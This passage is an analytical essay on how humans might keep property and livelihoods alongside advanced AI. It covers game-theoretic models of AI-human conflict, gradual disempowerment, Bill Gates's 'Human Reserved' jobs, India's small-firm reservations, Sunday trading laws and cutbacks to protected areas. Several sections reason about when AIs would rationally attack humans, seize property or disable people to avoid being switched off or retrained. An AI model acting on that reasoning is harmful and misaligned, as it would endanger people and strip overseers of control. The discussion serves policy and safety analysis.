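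None of this requires AIs to like people or share their instincts. Assadi thinks property is not much of a human instinct anyway, because hunter-gatherer bands typically make good hunters share their kills, and ridicule, shun and sometimes murder those who refuse. An AI that wanted only paperclips could take a job and buy them with its wages, and it might expect to get more that way than from a risky revolt.

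The weak point is the assumption that AIs will respect human property for fear of losing their own next. Filan objected that people kill pigs without worrying that AIs will copy the example. Assadi replied that pigs don't observe any rule against killing, and that most people have never thought about what AIs might one day do to them, whereas AIs will know from the start that better AIs are coming. But Filan noted that most people who work on AI risk, and so have thought about it a great deal, aren't vegetarians either, so the distant risk of setting a bad precedent doesn't seem to deter them.

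### Three rules that AIs might switch to

A property system could work well for AIs while excluding humans. Assadi considers three such systems and argues that switching to any of them would usually leave AIs worse off.

A single superintelligence that needed nobody else's work would also have nobody to frighten by seizing property. Assadi concedes that property rights would not help in that case, and argues only that this outcome is unlikely. One AI could pull far ahead if better AI sped up AI research, which in turn produced better AI. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. With this feedback, progress explodes if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Assadi gives about even odds that r has recently been above 1. But past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data, and a sudden explosion would leave no time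 to produce more, so Assadi puts the chance of one at 5–10%. The measurements behind r are extremely noisy, and the more likely an explosion is, the less reliable the proposal is.

If AIs could coordinate at a superhuman level and trusted one another completely, they could act as one and would not need property law to settle their disputes. Assadi replies that, in bargaining theory, even fully rational parties can fail to agree because they hide their true strength or can't bind themselves to a promise. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce their deals, but one of them could hide a back door in it. A large gap in skill also need not lead to robbery. Amazon runs on legal and software systems that an ice cream seller on a beach may never understand, yet it doesn't take his stock.

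**AIs only.** Assadi asked why AIs would respect each other's property but not humans', when future alliances could mix the two or set AIs against each other. Treating AIs as slaves would be one way to create that division, and slave revolts have often ended in massacres of free people. Filan thought AIs might have a stronger motive for conquest than humans do. If the best AIs did 60% of the work and weaker ones did 40%, the best could seize the others' computers and run more copies of themselves. Americans who conquered Alaska couldn't use it to increase their own numbers nearly so fast. Assadi replied that computers are easier to destroy than land, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap models, so the conquerors might just have to rebuild the weaker AIs.

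Assadi argues from history that conquerors seldom take everything. The Mongols are said to have planned to kill the Chinese they had conquered and use the land as pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. Tasmania came nearest to a total loss. Its people had been cut off for some 12,000 years and had no government for settlers to negotiate with. Assadi infers that AIs are more dangerous if they arrive suddenly as a separate society than if they grow up inside human law. The treaties that the United States made with Native American nations and then broke are harder for this argument to explain, because the two sides did have agreements. Assadi calls the breach irrational because it gave other tribes a reason not to negotiate, but that incentive did not protect the people who lost their land.

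One robbery might also set off others. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5% chance of seizing some human property, and that the first seizure left the rest with less reason to hold back. If the chances were independent, 139 such AIs would make a first seizure more likely than not. Assadi, who made the proposal, hopes that AIs would police one another. He guesses that the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement is about 5–10% with shared property rights and perhaps double that without them, so even he expects the proposal to remove only about half of the danger.

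### How small trades could keep the peace

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, start from current law, under which an AI is its owner's property. They argue that a company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from the company's, because that AI wastes expensive computers. The AI will want to prevent this, and since the police and the army would side with the company, the AI has a reason to disable humans in general. Each side also has a reason to strike so hard that the other can't strike back.

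Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game with two players, and give each outcome a payoff:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful opponent, and 1,000 instead of nothing against a hostile one. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off.

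Forbidding humans to delete AIs would not reliably solve the problem. In the model, a right not to be deleted transfers some amount t from humans to AIs, while humans still make the AIs work for them. The AIs will obey only if t is more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting. Humans will keep to the arrangement only if their remaining 5,000 − t is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AIs alone. Any t between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions, but no t does if a one-sided attack earns humans 3,999 instead of 5,000. AIs would also have good reason to doubt a promise not to delete them, since humans would gain by breaking it.

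Because both sides gain from contracts, Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make them, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as an AI designing a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side and the two can keep trading, whereas an attack yields at most 5,000 and ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

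That total counts a trade in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of trades needed, but this holds only if the discounting is slight. If each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/d, and this exceeds 5,000 only when d is below 0.06%. With one trade a day, peace remains the AI's better option at discount rates of up to about 20% a year, but with one trade a month the limit falls to 0.7% a year. An AI that discounts the future more steeply than that would do better to attack, however many trades were on offer.

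The payoffs are only illustrative. The scheme depends on how the steady gains from trade compare with the gain from a single seizure, and AIs can repeat that comparison every day. It will favor seizure if AIs become strong enough to win easily, or if human work loses its value. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would then fail. They hope that comparative advantage will keep people employed, which runs into the limits described in the last section. If AIs are shortest of chips, they might pay people to look after the servers. If they are shortest of energy, people use up the scarce resource just by staying alive, and an AI would do better to "let humans starve in the dark".

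Even in the most favourable version of the game, each side should attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think law can help, because granting AIs rights would publicly show, at some sacrifice, that humans mean to cooperate. They also point to evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today, and in an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But both studies were of people dealing with other people, and each side could keep producing things the other wanted.

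Peace might not leave people with much, either. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could then expect 40% from fighting, so it would prefer any settlement that gave it more. If AIs would instead win 99% of the time and the war would destroy only 2%, they could expect 97% from fighting and would refuse any settlement that left people with more than 3%.

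### Losing ground without a robbery

People could lose most of what they have even if everyone obeys property law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Once machines do the work, people lose their wages and can no longer afford much of that spending. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more people.

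People may stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy or, in a harsher outcome, AIs may outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they can't afford necessities. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar accounts, points out that these accounts assume AI keeps improving without interruption. If progress stalled while some essential work still needed people, they would keep some of their bargaining power.

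Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that humans could keep owning companies and living on the profits in a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all the capital at the start. Millidge compares these human owners to the feudal aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution. In the online discussion, one reader objected that aristocrats were individuals with interests of their own, and that many gained from industry or became industrialists themselves. The objection is fair as history, but it is less reassuring for people who could invest in the new economy and never usefully work in it.

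Owners who only collect income also tend to fall behind. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* recounts the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that American universities with larger endowments earned higher returns between 1980 and 2010, which Piketty attributed partly to better money managers. AIs might well be better investors than people, and they wouldn't need to spend money on food. Suppose people begin with 90% of all capital, and AI-owned capital grows ten percentage points a year faster than theirs. AIs would own half of everything after 22 years and 99% after 68. Assadi also expects AIs to own most property eventually, but doesn't think this has to harm anyone. People might be much richer than they are now, but they would be relying on property law when AIs owned nearly all the property.

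The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares humans in that position to pensioners. An American with a six-figure salary pays roughly 20% of it to old people, mostly strangers, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. AIs might support humans for the same reason, as long as the tax isn't so high that they leave. A reader replied that groups that lose all their economic power rarely keep their political power. Pensioners are also in a stronger position than these humans would be, because pensioners vote and most taxpayers expect to grow old, while few AIs would expect to become human.

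### A family's land and a data centre

Even if the law continues to protect ownership, people could lose their homes because of taxes. In an invented example, a family owns a hectare of land with a house and a large garden. The land is worth $200,000, and the yearly tax is 1% of its market value, so the family pays $2,000 out of an income of $80,000.

Then a data centre on the same hectare could earn $500,000 a year after all costs except land. Investors who want a 5% return will pay $10 million for the land. The tax rises to $100,000, which is $20,000 more than the family's income, although nobody has raised the tax rate or trespassed. Even if the price of the land rose more gradually, by 20% a year, and the family's income grew by 5%, the tax would exceed the income in about 28 years.

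The family can sell and become rich. It could spend $1 million on a tenth of a hectare nearby, where the tax would be $10,000, and earn $450,000 a year on the remaining $9 million. Property law would have protected the family's wealth but not the garden or the village, since the neighbours would get the same tax bill and the same offer. An enclave could break up this way, one sale at a time, with every seller better off financially. Inalienable title would forbid such sales, but without a tax exemption it would leave the residents with a bill they couldn't pay.

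Assadi's deterrent doesn't help here because the tax applies to human and AI landowners alike, so weaker AIs would see no sign that owners who aren't useful are being robbed. AI owners can pay the tax because they use the land in the way that sets its price. Salib and Goldstein observe that few governments tax foreign companies or non-voting immigrants into ruin, since they would lose what those groups contribute. But a family that only lives on its land contributes nothing the government would miss, and it can't move the land abroad.

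A government could instead tax the land according to its present use, as many American states do with farms. The family could then stay, but the government would give up $98,000 a year in tax on that one hectare, and the economy would lose whatever the data centre could have added. The exemption would in effect be a small reserve, with an opportunity cost that rose with the price of land. It would last only while people had the political power to defend it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that power.

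### People who own nothing, and values nobody pays for

If the family had rented its hectare, the landlord would have received the $10 million and told the family to leave. Shared property law protects people in proportion to what they own, so it offers almost nothing to tenants, people in debt or children who will inherit nothing. These are the people who most need wages. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour weakens society's reasons to care about people and makes those who already hold power harder to dislodge.

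*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes an optimistic version from the blog No Set Gauge, which is something like a richer and more unequal Norway. AI takes the place of oil and everyone lives well on the proceeds, but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world. Even this outcome depends on somebody deciding to share the proceeds, which property law doesn't require.

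Governments could give everyone a stake before wages collapsed, but people could still legally lose their stakes through bad luck, careless heirs, or deals with AIs that were much better than them at persuasion and contract details. A rule against selling the stakes would prevent many of these losses, but it would bring back the kind of special protection for humans that shared law was supposed to make unnecessary.

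Values depend on money in the same way. A monastery with a large endowment could last for centuries because it can pay for its own upkeep. A language whose speakers are all poor has no such fund, and nobody can protect a wild river by buying it if it isn't for sale. Even a rich owner can't secure some ways of living alone, because they also depend on what other people do. For example, a baker who owns a shop can close it every Sunday but has no right to make other bakeries close.

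## Reserving jobs and rest days for people

A legislature can make all bakers close on Sundays, which no single baker can do. It could also forbid them to replace their staff with machines. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, proposed protecting some jobs in this way in an essay on his website, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (August 2026). He calls the protected work "Human Reserved". According to the technology news site GeekWire, his model is the nature reserve, where people could build but choose not to because they would lose too much.

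### Permanent and temporary reserves

Gates described two forms of the idea in an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026). The permanent form would keep certain jobs for people forever, and he suggested childcare and jury service. The temporary form would protect workers who can't realistically start another career, such as factory workers near retirement. An abridged reprint of the essay, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, gives the example of a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and probably wouldn't find a job in a care home fulfilling. For some jobs, Gates would phase AI in over years or decades.

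The protector has to do much less under the temporary form, because the promise can end when the builder retires in about ten years. In the model from the first section, V + P would have to start at 1.35 times the opportunity cost for the protection to last ten years at 3% annual growth, and at 20 times at 30% growth.

Permanent reserves may have more support, though, because customers often want a person. In *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), a set of extracts in the Italian newspaper Il Foglio, Gates recalls that his father, who died of Alzheimer's in 2020, had carers who knew when he was hungry even if he couldn't tell them. Gates also thinks a robot shouldn't tell a patient about an incurable disease, although it could. If most patients agree, hospitals have their own reasons to send a doctor. Someone buying a house may not care who laid the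 bricks, so buyers as well as employers may oppose a rule that protects bricklayers.

Gates has tried to estimate how many jobs such rules could save. He told Axios that people might initially keep 40% in what he called a very extreme version, and that he couldn't get the figure any higher. GeekWire reports that he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to explore ways of reaching 40%, including shorter workdays and earlier retirement to share out the remaining work. If the 40% refers to hours, sharing them equally among today's workers would cut a 40-hour week to 16 hours. If it refers to jobs and already assumes shorter workdays, people would keep less than 40% of the work.

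This is one person's rough guess, and it applies only "initially". If Carlsmith is right that human labour can't stay competitive in the long run, every job on the list would last only as long as the rule reserving it.

### What a reserved job costs

Gates would combine the reserves with taxes on robots and on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count to measure use of their models. American employers pay payroll tax on wages but can usually deduct the full cost of a robot immediately, which encourages them to choose robots over workers.

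Taxing robots and workers equally would not change many employers' minds. Gates gives the example of a $20-an-hour worker replaced by a robot that costs $10 an hour. The employer's 7.65% payroll tax raises the worker's cost to $21.53, so the robot would have to be taxed at more than 115% before the employer preferred the worker. If the robot's cost then fell by 20% a year, the necessary tax would pass 550% within five years. Gates expects the tax only to slow replacement a little and to raise money for retraining and a stronger safety net. He accepts that it would be inefficient, but thinks an economy enriched by AI could afford it.

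A ban doesn't need this constant adjustment, but it also has an opportunity cost. In the same example, someone has to pay an extra $10 an hour for the human, or $20,000 over a working year of 2,000 hours. If the robot were free, the extra cost would still be only $40,000, the worker's whole wage. So if a machine does exactly the same work as the person, the opportunity cost of reserving the job can't exceed the worker's wage, whereas the price of land has no upper limit. Wages could rise and increase that maximum, but in a fast-growing economy the extra cost might still become easier to bear.

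The ceiling disappears once the machine does the job better. If an AI finds cancers that human doctors miss, some patients will die because diagnosis is reserved for humans. Few governments would defend that for long, and they probably shouldn't. Childcare and juries are safer choices because much of their value to people comes from having humans do them. An AI jury that was right more often would still lack the citizen participation that many people value.

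Gates seems to recognise this problem. He told Axios that he wouldn't completely ban AI from education or health care, and that a law could instead protect the profession while its members used AI to do better work. But such a law would be much easier to evade than a ban.

### Choosing the jobs and catching cheats

Suppose a law says that only humans may teach, and a school buys an AI that plans lessons, marks essays and answers pupils' questions. A teacher who used to take 30 pupils could now supervise 300, so the school could obey the law with a tenth of the staff. To save the other jobs, the government would have to set a maximum class size, or specify which tasks teachers must do personally and then check that they had done them. Inspectors can spot a robot on a building site more easily than they can tell whether an AI wrote the documents a lawyer signs. A rule that required only a human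 signature would soon offer little real protection.

Gates asks who would choose the reserved jobs and how to stop firms from cheating, and says that society will have to work out the answers in public. The choice is difficult partly because each worker in a reserved occupation gains a lot, while the higher prices are spread across many more customers who each lose a little. Occupations with strong unions or professional bodies might therefore get on the list ahead of occupations with a better case for being reserved.

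Foreign competition also makes it harder to reserve jobs for people. Gates describes how one firm that automates and lowers its prices puts pressure on the rest to follow. A national law can bind every firm in the country, but customers there can still buy from abroad, and Gates asks what would happen to trade if one country let robots make a product and another didn't. Suppose a shirt costs $30 to make by hand and $10 with robots. A 200% tariff would raise the cost of the imported shirt to $30, which would protect the shirtmakers' sales at home, but shoppers would pay more and the shirtmakers' exports would get no help.

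The jobs that Gates most wants to reserve permanently are also among the hardest to import, because robots abroad can't easily look after a child in Ohio, sit on a local jury or hold a patient's hand. Factory work is much more exposed to foreign competition. Construction is only partly protected, because a foreign factory could make whole rooms and ship them to the site.

### India's reserved products

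For nearly fifty years, India reserved part of its economy for small firms, protecting them from large firms rather than protecting people from machines. *In With the Big, Out With the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) describes how the policy worked and measures what happened when it ended.

The government thought small manufacturers would employ more of the country's surplus workers. In 1967 it reserved 47 products for them, and by 1996 the list had grown to more than 1,000. The only criterion mentioned in official documents was whether small firms could make the product. An official expert committee and a later economist called the choices arbitrary.

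The law defined a small firm mainly by its equipment. By 1999 a small firm could own at most 10 million rupees' worth of plant and machinery, valued at its original price. Large firms that already made a reserved product could continue but not expand, and new large firms could enter only if they promised to export most of their output. The equipment limit discouraged small firms from growing, since a firm that bought too many machines risked losing the right to make its product.

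India opened its economy to more foreign trade in 1991 but left the reservations in place. Small firms then had to compete with imports, often from companies not bound by India's size limits. The reservations still kept large Indian manufacturers out of the market, which increasingly protected foreign producers as well as small Indian firms. Customers also wanted better goods, and new technology made many products harder to manufacture on a small scale. Officials worried that the few large firms with permission to continue could act as monopolies.

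The reserve had grown for three decades when a special committee reviewed the list in 1995. The government removed 15 products in 1997 and 51 in 2002. It then removed about 100 to 250 a year from 2003 to 2008, which left 22, and removed the last of these in 2015.

Because products lost their protection in different years, Martin and colleagues could compare factories that had already lost it with others that hadn't, or that had never had it. They used a government survey of about 30,000 registered factories a year from 2000 to 2007 and estimated

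y_it = β·D_it + α_i + α_t + ω_it.

Here y_it is the logarithm of an outcome, such as employment, at factory i in year t. D_it is 0 before the government ends the reservation of the factory's main reserved product and 1 afterwards. α_i captures lasting differences between factories, α_t captures whatever affected all of them in a given year, and ω_it is the remaining error. β is the change in y_it associated with losing the reservation.

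Average employment across all factories hardly changed, because big gains at some offset big losses at others. The table gives the estimates as percentages. "Large" factories are those above the 10-million-rupee limit, and newcomers are factories that started making a product only after the government stopped reserving it.

| Type of factory | Change in employment | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
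| Small, already making the product | −6% | −6% |
| Small newcomer | +2% (statistically unclear) | +27% |
| Large, already making the product | +4% | +5% |
| Large newcomer | +14% | +17% |

The smallest and oldest factories cut the most jobs. Factories just below the limit had some of the greatest growth, which suggests the rule had been holding them back.

Martin and colleagues found no unusual growth in the years before a product lost its protection. Such growth would have suggested that the government freed products whose markets were already about to grow, which would make the end of the reservations look better than it was. They also assigned false dates to randomly chosen products 100 times, and the actual estimates for employment and output were far above nearly all the estimates this produced.

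To estimate the overall effect on jobs, they compared 339 districts by the share of their 2000 employment in products that the government later stopped reserving. The average district's exposure was associated with a 6% rise in factory employment, and they found no clear change in unregistered workshops. Some of those jobs may have come from neighbouring districts, since employment tended to grow less where neighbours lost more of their reservations. That estimate is imprecise, but taken at face value it would reduce the gain to about 2.5% for a district whose neighbours were equally exposed.

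These results indicate that India's policy held back the employment it was meant to create. But they are a poor guide to how reserving jobs for humans would affect employment, because the large factories that replaced small ones hired people, while a company that used AI to enter a formerly human market might hire almost nobody. The political history is more relevant. India's reserve came under pressure from imports, changing technology and customers who wanted better products, and a reserve for human workers would face the same pressures. If AI also made the gap between protected and unprotected producers grow faster than it did in India, the reserve would probably last less than thirty years.

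### Why shops close together

A Sunday closing law spares shopkeepers and their staff from having to choose between a day off and their customers.

Suppose two shops each make a profit of $1,000 a week when both close on Sundays, and that customers would buy no more in total if the shops opened. Opening on Sunday would cost each shop $200 in wages and other expenses. If only one shop opens, it takes $400 of profit from the other, so it makes $1,200 that week and its rival makes $600. The rival can win back the $400 by opening too. Both shops then make $800, and both have staff working on Sundays.

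This is the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, and a law that closes both shops solves it. Neither owner has to trust the other or lose customers in order to rest. Enforcing the law is also much easier than checking whether a lawyer or an AI wrote a contract, since anyone walking past can see that a shop is open.

The example assumes that Sunday opening only moves sales from one shop or day to another, which is the assumption most favourable to the law. The economist Gordon Tullock similarly argued in 1975 that shops might lose profits when a Sunday law ended, but a 1984 study found evidence against this. The economist Maarten Goos later found that repeal generally increased employment in the industries that the laws had covered, though perhaps partly by reducing it elsewhere. Sunday closing also inconveniences customers who work from Monday to Saturday. Retailers have not always agreed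 on whether the laws are worthwhile. Small American businesses were more likely than large ones to support them, and labour unions argued on both sides.

### How most American states lost their Sunday laws

American Sunday laws date to 1610, and all thirteen colonies had them, according to *The Church vs. the Mall* (Gruber and Hungerman, 2006). Bans on most Sunday shopping, often called blue laws, were still fairly common in the mid-twentieth century.

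In 1961, the Supreme Court upheld Sunday closing laws in *McGowan v. Maryland*, but it left courts free to strike down a law if its choice of banned activities had nothing to do with its purpose. This left the laws seriously vulnerable, because legislatures had filled them with odd exemptions. On Sundays, shops in Arkansas could sell film and flashbulbs but not cameras, and shops in some New Jersey counties could sell disposable nappies but not washable ones. Opponents challenged many of the laws and sometimes won.

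Legislatures repealed other Sunday laws, for widely varying reasons. Texas changed its law partly because the industries the law regulated had lobbied for the change, and a former governor led the effort in South Carolina. Sydney Schlesinger, a businessman, helped many communities in and around New Jersey keep their laws. A 1987 study found that none of the social and economic conditions it examined, including politics, union strength and the share of women in work, consistently predicted which states had Sunday laws. All but eight states once had them. By 2006 only 13 still had some statewide ban or let local governments decide, according to the Pew Research Center (2006).

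The law's supporters had to win every time, in court and in the legislature, and the exemptions they granted to make it tolerable gave their opponents something to attack. A list of human-reserved jobs would probably have similar problems. If it included childcare but not primary teaching, for example, someone would have to justify the difference in court.

### What repeal did to churchgoing

The repeal of Sunday closing laws is an unusually clean test of whether a demanding practice needs protection from competition, because it did not close churches or move services. Gruber and Hungerman's *The Church Versus the Mall* (2008) compares churchgoing before and after shops opened on Sundays, using the different dates on which states repealed the laws.

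The two economists used only states with a clear change in the law. They left out states where counties or cities made the decision, where the date was uncertain, or where exemptions had already made the ban almost meaningless. They measured attendance with the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and donations with a national survey of household spending. They also examined forty years of budgets from four large Christian denominations.

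Attendance fell by about 5% after repeal. Liberty, a magazine about religious freedom, reports that in the 2006 version, about 15% of weekly churchgoers began to attend less regularly, contributions fell by 13%, and churches' spending fell by 6.3%. MIT News reports that giving to other charities didn't change.

Gruber and Hungerman found no decline in religion before repeal that could account for their results. This counts against the explanation that states repealed their laws because fewer people cared about Sunday. People also did not leave non-religious organisations at a similar rate, as they might have if they were losing interest in community life in general. If states had stopped enforcing their laws before repealing them, the study would have underestimated the effect of repeal.

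Repeal also had effects outside the churches. Drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious before repeal, and the gap in heavy drinking between them and non-religious people narrowed by about half. Gerber, Gruber and Hungerman (2015) estimate in *Does Church Attendance Cause People to Vote?* that repeal reduced voter turnout by about one percentage point. According to Religion News Service, the economist Danny Cohen-Zada and colleagues compared states that repealed their laws with other states and concluded that the decline in religious participation explained an important part of a fall in women's happiness over three decades.

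A 5% fall is fairly small for a practice that had just lost a legal protection older than the country, and most churchgoers still went. But some regular churchgoers had kept the habit partly because they had little else to do, and the churches lost them even though nobody restricted worship. This kind of erosion, in which insiders leave, might be much larger if the alternative were more tempting than a shopping mall. A rule that closed shops would not stop people from choosing an alternative they could enjoy at home.

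### A compromise in England and a constitutional rule in Germany

England and Wales lost part of their Sunday protection after large shops stopped obeying the law. The Shops Act 1950 banned most Sunday trading but, like the American laws, had a long and inconsistent list of exceptions. In 1986 the House of Commons narrowly rejected a bill from Margaret Thatcher's government to remove the restrictions. Some large retailers opened anyway, and for several years illegal Sunday trading went on openly across the country. Local councils had to take the retailers to court, and B&Q, a home improvement chain, fought its cases as far as the European Court of Justice.

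The Sunday Trading Act 1994 replaced the ban with a compromise. Shops with more than 280 square metres of floor space could open for six consecutive hours between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., and smaller shops could choose their own hours. Shop workers gained a right to refuse Sunday work. This weaker rule has proved harder to remove than the old one. The government suspended it for eight weeks around the 2012 London Olympics, but in 2016 the Commons voted by 317 to 286 against letting local councils extend the hours. Small shops have a commercial reason to defend the rule, because their larger competitors must close on Sunday evenings.

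German law gives Sunday more protection. The constitution of 1919 declared Sundays and public holidays to be days of rest from work and of "spiritual elevation", and the present constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, kept the clause. Removing it would take a two-thirds majority in both houses of parliament, which is an example of entrenchment. An ordinary majority can still decide which shops may open and when, but people who think a law goes too far can challenge it in court.

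They did so after a 2006 reform let each German state set its own shopping hours. Berlin allowed shops to open on up to ten Sundays a year, including all four Advent Sundays before Christmas. The city's Protestant and Catholic churches complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 1 December 2009 the Court ruled that Berlin could not open its shops on four Sundays in a row without a sufficiently important reason, and that retailers' wish to make money and customers' ordinary wish to shop were not enough.

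That reasoning blocks the kind of pressure that ended most American laws, because a German state can't justify Sunday shopping by demand alone, however large. The churches also had a right to bring the case, so the protection didn't depend on a government choosing to defend it. It still depended on the judges, and on politicians willing to obey them.

In 2026 most German shops still have to close on most Sundays. The exceptions include petrol stations, railway station shops and bakeries with limited hours. States can also permit a few shopping Sundays a year, usually for a festival or other special event. Churches and trade unions still go to court over events they think are only excuses to sell things.

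The largest recent exception to the Sunday closing rule is for shops without staff. Hesse's highest administrative court decided in December 2023 that the Tegut chain's small automated supermarkets had to close on Sundays like any other shop. The state changed its law in 2024 to let automated shops of up to 120 square metres open, and Bavaria followed in 2025 with a limit of 150 square metres. These exceptions seem compatible with giving shop workers a day off, since nobody has to stand at the till, but they reverse the law's effect on competition. A small grocer that replaces its staff can gain up to 52 days of trading a year over one that keeps them and must close.

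## National parks and other protected areas: how often governments cut them back

Germany's exemptions for shops without staff narrowed its Sunday law without repealing it. Governments often narrow the protection of national parks and nature reserves in the same way. Researchers' records of these cutbacks go back to 1892 and cover dozens of countries, so they give a better idea of how often protectors go back on a promise than the history of any single law can.

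Researchers call these changes PADDD, short for protected area downgrading, downsizing and degazettement. A government downgrades a protected area when it relaxes the rules inside it, for example to allow a road. It downsizes the area when it moves the boundary to exclude some land, and degazettes it when it abolishes the area. All three are changes to the law, so illegal logging in a park doesn't count as PADDD.

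### Counting the cutbacks

In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues compiled records of governments cutting back protected areas. They searched legal archives and consulted experts in the United States and the nine countries of Amazonia, then added records from 66 other countries. Some of the added records also came from systematic searches, while others were cases that researchers had found by chance or volunteers had sent in.

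Governments cut back protected areas 3,749 times in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. They loosened the rules 2,705 times, removed land 698 times and abolished a protected area 346 times. They took about 520,000 square kilometres out of protection and loosened the rules on 1.66 million. Some land is counted in both figures. Altogether, the changes affected an area about the size of Mexico.

Industrial extraction or development, such as mining, oil drilling, dams or large-scale farming, was the immediate cause of 62% of the 3,015 events for which that cause is known. Local demand for land, including villages and land claims, caused another 28%. Governments later reversed 24% of all the events and compensated for 5% by protecting land elsewhere.

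These figures fit the idea that a protection is most at risk when somebody could profit from ending it. But they don't show how often a profitable opportunity leads to a cutback, because nobody has a list of the mines and dams that companies would have proposed if the law had allowed them.

PADDDtracker, the public database of these events, listed more than 4,400 in 74 countries up to 2020, 61% of them with industrial causes. *Protected Areas Under Threat* (2025), a study of Myanmar, reports that a later version listed 4,962 events in 78 countries up to 2021, though that number may include proposals that governments never adopted.

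Even the newest count is probably much too low. The global database listed one event for Myanmar, but researchers who searched the country's official gazette, national archives and forest plans found 73 events from 1989 to 2020. One wildlife sanctuary, Pidaung, had lost 83% of its land. Golden Kroner and colleagues also call their figures conservative, because many countries' legal documents are hard to obtain.

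More than three-quarters of the recorded events date from 2000 or later. This doesn't mean that the average park has become less secure, since governments now have far more protected areas to cut. The number has grown from a handful in 1900 to more than 200,000 now, according to *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement* (Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues, 2019). Recent laws are probably also easier to find than old ones.

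### What share of protected areas is affected

The 3,749 events took place in 3,048 protected areas, about 1.5% of the 200,000 total. This share may be too low, because it counts every area in a country that nobody has searched as one whose protection never changed.

Systematic searches give much higher figures. Golden Kroner and colleagues report that governments had cut back 12% of the state-designated protected areas in Amazonia, 20% of those on land in Australia and 43% of those in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In Myanmar, the government had cut back 20 of 46 areas, also 43%.

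These percentages describe the past, and most protected areas are young. For an enclave that people hope will last for centuries, the risk over a longer period matters more. Suppose governments have cut back a share p of areas by the time the average area is a years old, and that the yearly risk is constant. The chance of at least one cutback within 100 years is then

1 − (1 − p)^(100/a).

The average ages in the table are assumptions, chosen only to show how the risk builds up.

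| Place | Areas cut back so far | Chance within 100 years, if the average age is 50 | If the average age is 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonia | 12% | 23% | 40% |
| Australia (land) | 20% | 36% | 59% |
| Myanmar and the Democratic Republic of the Congo | 43% | 68% | 89% |

The risk may change over time. If AI made the economy grow much faster, the past rate would probably underestimate the future risk. The table also counts a permit for one power line the same as the abolition of a whole park.

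The share varied widely across the Amazonian countries, from 85% in Colombia and 43% in Peru to 4% in Brazil and zero in Suriname and Guyana. Colombia and Peru had changed national laws to allow mining, farming or infrastructure in many protected areas at once, and later reversed many of these changes. Bolivia's share was only 5%, but a low share can reflect weak initial protection. Bolivia permits extraction in some protected areas from the day it creates them, so a new oil permit there does not count as a cutback.

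A single law can also affect every protected area in a country at once. In 2015 the Congolese parliament allowed the government to authorise oil exploration in protected areas. Qin and colleagues classify this as a downgrade of them all, which would raise the Congolese share from 43% to 100%.

The losses look smaller when measured by area. About 15% of the world's land, or roughly 20 million square kilometres, was protected in 2018. The 520,000 square kilometres that governments had removed from protection would be about 2.5% of that. The total protected area has also kept growing. Ecuador's Yasuní National Park grew from 6,330 to nearly 10,000 square kilometres, even though the government repeatedly relaxed the park's rules for oil companies.

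A new park can sometimes make up for the loss of an old one for wildlife, but a similar exchange would help people who live in an enclave much less. If a government opened their valley to industry and protected a larger one elsewhere, the total protected area would grow, but the residents would still have to move.

### Small events and large ones

Counts of events can be very misleading, as the American figures show. Golden Kroner and colleagues found 269 federal events between 1892 and 2017, but 186 of them came from one National Park Service regulation. That regulation, issued in 2016, provisionally let Native American tribes gather plants for traditional purposes if this had no significant ecological impact. It counts as a downgrade in every park where it loosened the rules, though few people would call it a threat to the parks.

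Of the 269 events, 34 (13%) involved industrial extraction or development. Without the plant-gathering rule, those 34 would make up 41% of the remaining 83 events. President Trump's 2017 cuts to two Utah monuments made up less than 1% of the events but 52% of all the land the federal government had removed from protection since 1892.

Worldwide, 89% of events came from legal actions that affected more than one protected area, so governments made far fewer than 3,749 separate decisions. Areas that depend on the same law can all lose their protection together, which means enclaves would be much safer under separate statutes than under a single one.

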